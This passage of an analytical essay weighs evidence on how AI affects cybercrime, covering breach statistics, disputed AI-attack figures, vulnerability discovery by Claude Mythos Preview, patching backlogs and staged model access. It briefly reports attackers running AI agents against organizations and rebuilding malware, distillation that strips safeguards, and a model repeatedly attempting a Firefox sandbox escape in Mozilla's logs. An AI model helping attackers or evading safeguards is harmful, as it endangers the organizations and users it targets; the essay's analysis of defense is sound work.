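Slow patching explains at least part of the rise in exploitation. According to CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* (2026), the DBIR's researchers attribute the rise more to organizations' growing inability to keep up with patches than to AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, a security company that supplied some of the data, reports a significant increase in the number of flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. It also reports that the median time to patch, previously 32 days, had increased. With more flaws left open for longer, attackers could break in more often even if their methods had not improved.

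Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest frontier models. Its press release nevertheless says that AI is "fundamentally reshaping the cybersecurity industry", a stronger claim than its researchers make about the exploitation figures.

Mandiant's records also suggest that much of the shift began earlier. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that exploits were the most common way into victims' systems for the sixth year running in 2025, at 32% of cases, so they were already ahead before ChatGPT came out. The share of cases starting with email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. Phishing is the task that language models made easier first, so if AI were simply driving the totals, we would expect its share to have risen. Criminals may be sending far more phishing emails while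 filters stop most of them, but in that case the extra emails are not causing many of the serious intrusions that Mandiant investigates.

AI's effect on attacks is now hard to separate from the supply of software flaws. Martin reports that big vendors are fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October 2026 alone. Horne credits AI with finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster. If attackers then exploit one of these flaws on a machine that hasn't been updated, AI has contributed to the attack even if the attackers never used it.

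Better detection can also raise the number of reported intrusions, even if no more take place. Organizations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% the year before.

The FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. PPC Land reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. Even if none of those crimes would have happened without AI, they would account for only 15% of the year's increase in complaints. The FBI warned that the figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They probably are, since a victim can report a cloned voice or a fake video but has no way of knowing that a model wrote an ordinary-looking email.

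### Two inflated-looking statistics

CrowdStrike announced with its annual report in February 2026 that AI-enabled attacks had surged 89% in 2025. SecurityBrief describes the same finding as an 89% increase in operations by "AI-enabled adversaries". Under the second wording, the count could include every intrusion by a gang that once used a chatbot to polish its emails, even intrusions in which AI played no part.

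The number of groups counted as AI-enabled may also have grown. Suppose a security company considers ten groups AI-enabled one year and 19 the next, and all 19 carry out 100 intrusions in both years. Its count of operations by AI-enabled groups would rise by 90%, from 1,000 to 1,900, without any additional attacks. If CrowdStrike followed the same groups in both years, its figure avoids this problem, but we would still need to know how much other groups' activity grew.

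CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits from reporting alarming numbers, but some of what it publishes is still useful. Breakout time has a defined start and end, so a skeptic can at least argue about what it measures. The 89% figure depends on a judgment about which attackers use AI, so it is better evidence that known AI users were active than that AI nearly doubled the number of attacks.

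A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management had the same problem a year earlier. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 2,800 ransomware incidents from 2024 and attributed 80.83% of them to "threat actors utilizing AI", as quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. An MIT Sloan blog post turned this into the claim that 80% of ransomware attacks now use AI. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

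Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks ransomware groups, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major group as using AI. The groups included Emotet, a malware operation that he said had not existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, said the paper seemed to count any attack by a group known to use AI for anything at all, without explaining how that use was known. Techzine reports that MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title.

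The critics were right about the method, but one of Beaumont's arguments is weaker than it seems. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont as saying that incident responders still see "the classics", such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. They do, and Constantin reports much the same from the NCSC, where four familiar routes accounted for 88% of incidents at large organizations. But an AI agent can log in with a stolen password just as a person can, so the route in is weak evidence of whether a person or an AI carried out the attack.

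### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can also study the forums where criminals trade tools and advice, an approach associated with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre at the University of Cambridge. The forums provide more direct evidence about ordinary offenders than the AI companies' reports do.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found that AI had changed cybercrime little by the end of 2025. People who could already program used AI in place of copied code, error checking and cheat sheets. People with few skills gained little from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and a model writes it, and did better with ready-made scripts. Vibe coding spread widely in the criminal underground from the start of 2026, but it still worked well only for skilled users.

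The study casts more doubt on the claim that AI makes criminals more skilled than on the claim that it raises the volume of crime. It found early use of AI to automate and scale up the logistics of cybercrime, along with click fraud and other schemes that earn a little money many times over. This raises the volume of low-value crime, whose victims would rarely hire Mandiant. The study also suggests that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may be indirect, if layoffs and a weak job market push capable developers into it.

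The study appeared in March 2026, so it covers at most the first weeks of a year in which much changed. Its account of 2025 holds up well and matches the finding that most of the accounts Anthropic banned were preparing attacks rather than moving through networks. Its doubts about disruption look out of date for skilled attackers, who by the autumn were sending agents against hundreds of organizations. It is still unclear whether those doubts are right about beginners. Forum posts also reveal little about state groups and the more careful criminals, who have little reason to discuss their methods there.

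### The British forecasts so far

Attack totals do not confirm the NCSC's January 2024 forecast that AI would almost certainly bring more attacks, with greater impact, within two years. In its annual review later that year, the NCSC (2024) already described criminals as using AI in this way. Its count of nationally significant incidents then more than doubled, but later fell below its starting level. The forecast could still be right, since it concerned what AI would add, and there might have been fewer attacks without it. Individual cases support the forecast better than any of the official statistics do.

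The evidence that attacks have become faster is much stronger than the evidence that they have become more numerous, at least for the steps between first access and movement through the network. How much AI contributed to this is uncertain, and most of the fall in hand-off times probably comes from how criminals organize their business. The agency's May 2025 forecast of more attacks on systems without the latest fixes fits the rise in exploitation. However, about half of Verizon's data predates the forecast, and the researchers mainly blame slow patching.

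The agency's newest forecasts are too recent to judge. It thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Horne's warning of an unprecedented rise in incidents concerns the months after November 2026. Martin reports that at the time of the warning, experts had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but not yet a matching rise in exploitation.

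## Does automation help attackers or defenders more?

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. AI can shift this balance even if both sides get the same tools, because attackers and defenders use them for different jobs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that deciding which side is ahead overall is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push the balance toward defense either way. That is fair advice for governments, but a hospital setting its security budget still needs to know whether its own position is about to get worse.

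### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one way in. A company that patches 99% of its 1,000 machines still has 10 unpatched, and an AI agent can check all 1,000 cheaply. The attacker also loses little when an attempt fails. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

Defenders can tolerate fewer failures than attackers, because a faulty patch can take down the system it should protect. They have to test updates and keep services running, while an attacker can start as soon as a flaw is known. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple within about a week. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, take the outages as a sign that rushed patching is breaking systems.

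Having to rewrite malware after each detection used to slow attackers down. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware automatically, and Anthropic wrote that, "at least in theory", AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders". This argument applies most to security products that look for traces of known programs. It applies less to monitoring of behavior, because rebuilt malware still has to do something suspicious, such as copying a whole customer database at three in the morning.

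### The case for defenders

A software company has its own source code, can search it for flaws before release, and can remove a flaw for every user with one update. For example, in April 2026 Mozilla released version 150 of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws that were fixed in Firefox 148.

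In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers rate 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as opening a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla's recent AI searches also found 15- and 20-year-old bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

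An attacker usually couldn't take over a computer with just one of the 271 flaws, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, and getting out usually takes several flaws. Mozilla also rates severity largely by the kind of crash a flaw causes, and generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use it. The need to combine flaws also helps defenders, since fixing one can make the others useless. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that an earlier design change had closed.

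Similarly, an attacker needs only one way into a network, but then has to avoid detection at every later step. An intruder with an 80% chance of going unnoticed at each of five steps has only a 33% chance of getting through all of them unnoticed. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network did not have to avoid detection, because nobody was defending it.

### Flaws found, flaws fixed and patches installed

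Firefox is a favorable case for defense because paid engineers work on their own code. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, is a broader test. It gave about 50 organizations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

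Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
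| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. These rates are approximate because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

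Some of the reports in the backlog may not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. Security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they did check, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The severity ratings are more doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

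In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published more data, and the number of patches has grown. Still, a 12% patch rate is low for a project meant to get flaws fixed before attackers find them.

A patch doesn't protect a device until someone installs it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but a company that builds wolfSSL into its routers, for example, still has to include the fix in its own update, and the routers' owners have to install that update. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the project's maintainers release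 a fix, so it does not show how many devices have the fix.

### What happens when both sides invest more

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019), if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

Suppose a system contains *N* flaws that nobody has found. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker as a zero-day only if the defender has missed it, and the defender has missed a share of (*N* − *D*)/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero-days:

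*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

Suppose a system has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding them. If each finds two, the defender has missed 80% of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have 1.6 zero-days, or flaws the defender doesn't know about. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, which is the maximum. Beyond that point, the defender already knows about most of the flaws the attacker finds, so the expected number of zero-days falls, reaching zero when both have found all 10.

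Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the period, and that doubling the effort doubles the number of flaws found. Their model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, which the Glasswing figures show can be far from true. The last column below assumes instead that the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds.

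| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Zero-days if the defender fixes all it finds | Zero-days if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In this version of the model, the attacker's total never falls if defenders fix only half of what they find. Defenders have to fix more than half before extra searching by both sides helps them.

AI may also lead attackers and defenders to find more of the same flaws, because both will be using similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favors the defender. In the past there seems to have been little of it. WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) cites research by RAND, an American think tank, in which zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. There are small signs that the overlap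 is growing. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's records that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. But overlap helps only defenders who patch quickly. If they take months, attackers with similar tools can find and exploit the same flaws in the meantime.

The model's result also depends on both sides searching for flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that companies have to invest in defense for it to matter in practice. If only the attacker searches, *D* stays at zero and every flaw the attacker finds is a zero-day.

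Phishing may follow a different pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave it to later research, but they examine missile attacks on a ship, where they expect attackers to gain at every level of investment because each interceptor can miss. Phishing looks more like the missile case. If a mail filter misses 1% of fake messages, sending ten times as many gets ten times as many through. Running more copies of the same filter doesn't help, so defenders need a better one.

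### Do exploitable flaws run out?

The optimistic view depends on defenders eventually finding most of the flaws. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all". TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that defenders have a chance to win "decisively". Two weeks later, Mozilla's engineers were more cautious, writing that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs.

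The jump from 22 flaws to 271 suggests that a team can fix every flaw it has found and still have many left, although Mozilla had also improved its search methods in the meantime. The number of flaws in a program may be finite, but each stronger model may find more of them, so defenders may have to search the same code again each time.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to gain a decisive advantage only if they can find most flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. Mozilla plans to have AI check each change to Firefox's code as it arrives, which could matter more in the long run than fixing old bugs.

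The supply of flaws shows no sign of running out so far. Hendrix and Faler report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted flaws reported by 21 major organizations. In June, the number rated high or critical was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview, though greater interest in bug-hunting may explain part of the rise. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update, and myITforum's *Patching under AI pressure* (2026) puts the November figure at roughly 1,093. These counts don't establish whether the stock of flaws is limited or practically endless, because the early months of a search would look much the same either way.

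### Can users install patches fast enough?

In May 2026, the NCSC warned organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all the software they use. In Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'*, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse predicts a "forced correction" of technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when companies put short-term gains ahead of durable products. The agency advised fixing internet-facing systems first and turning on automatic updates where they don't interrupt service.

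Attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, so a wave of patches makes quick organizations safer and slow ones easier to attack. Many organizations are slow to patch. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, whereas attackers often need only days to exploit a flaw. Few organizations could afford the 1,000 contractors that Bank of America brought in to patch the bugs that Mythos Preview found.

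AI can speed up fixing flaws as well as finding them. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. Anthropic says patching was faster than in open-source projects largely because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that finding a flaw and drafting a fix are no longer the slowest steps. People still have to spend time checking, agreeing on and installing the fix.

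Defenders can also rely less on patches by taking measures that don't require knowing which flaw an attacker will use. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026), Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec urges organizations to assume that attackers will exploit their systems. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, similarly recommends that organizations take systems off the internet where possible, watch for unusual behavior and practice their response to a break-in.

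### Who gets the strongest models first?

Glasswing is an example of staged access, in which a developer gives a powerful model to trusted defenders before releasing it more widely. OpenAI has a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that letting defenders use advanced capabilities first was among the most effective responses (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

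There is some evidence that the restrictions have worked. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used Mythos-class models, although Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. The attackers still did considerable damage with weaker models, so holding back the strongest model limits the threat but does not remove it.

The head start may also be short. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On June 22, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned about frontier AI. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) includes the line "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop took this to mean that advanced hacking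 capabilities would be broadly available within the year, but the agencies gave no such date.

If the lag of 6 to 10 months mentioned earlier holds, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, could shorten the lag. In September, NSA (2026) and two other US agencies warned that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Meserole notes that a distilled model can pick up the original's skills without its safeguards.

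A head start of 6 to 10 months was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but it looks too short for open-source maintainers, who after almost seven months had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

### Small organizations and old equipment

In May 2025, the UK's NCSC predicted a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It saw only a "remote chance", meaning at most about 5%, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defense by 2027. Access alone would not be enough. New Zealand's NCSC warns that finding flaws benefits organizations only if they can weed out false alarms, decide which flaws matter most and fix them.

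Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be especially exposed, because automation makes them worth attacking.

Old equipment that the manufacturer no longer patches is a harder problem, because AI can help attackers find more flaws in it but can't give the owner an update to install. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such a machine never reaches the phase that favors defenders. The British NCSC advises replacing equipment that can't be brought back into support. That may take years for a hospital scanner or a pump controller, and until then the owner can only isolate it.

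Whether an organization gets security fixes depends on more than its size. A small firm that keeps its email and files with a large cloud provider gets many fixes automatically, while a large hospital may depend on machines that nobody updates.

The Five Eyes agencies expect AI to improve defense "over time" but say it is already speeding up threats. Anthropic also expects a risky period before software becomes much safer, so the main disagreement is about how long that period will last. It could be fairly short for companies that write their own software, update it automatically and watch their networks, but organizations with old equipment and no security staff could face it until they replace the equipment or pay someone else to run their systems. These organizations may become more attractive targets in the meantime, as well-defended companies become harder to break into.
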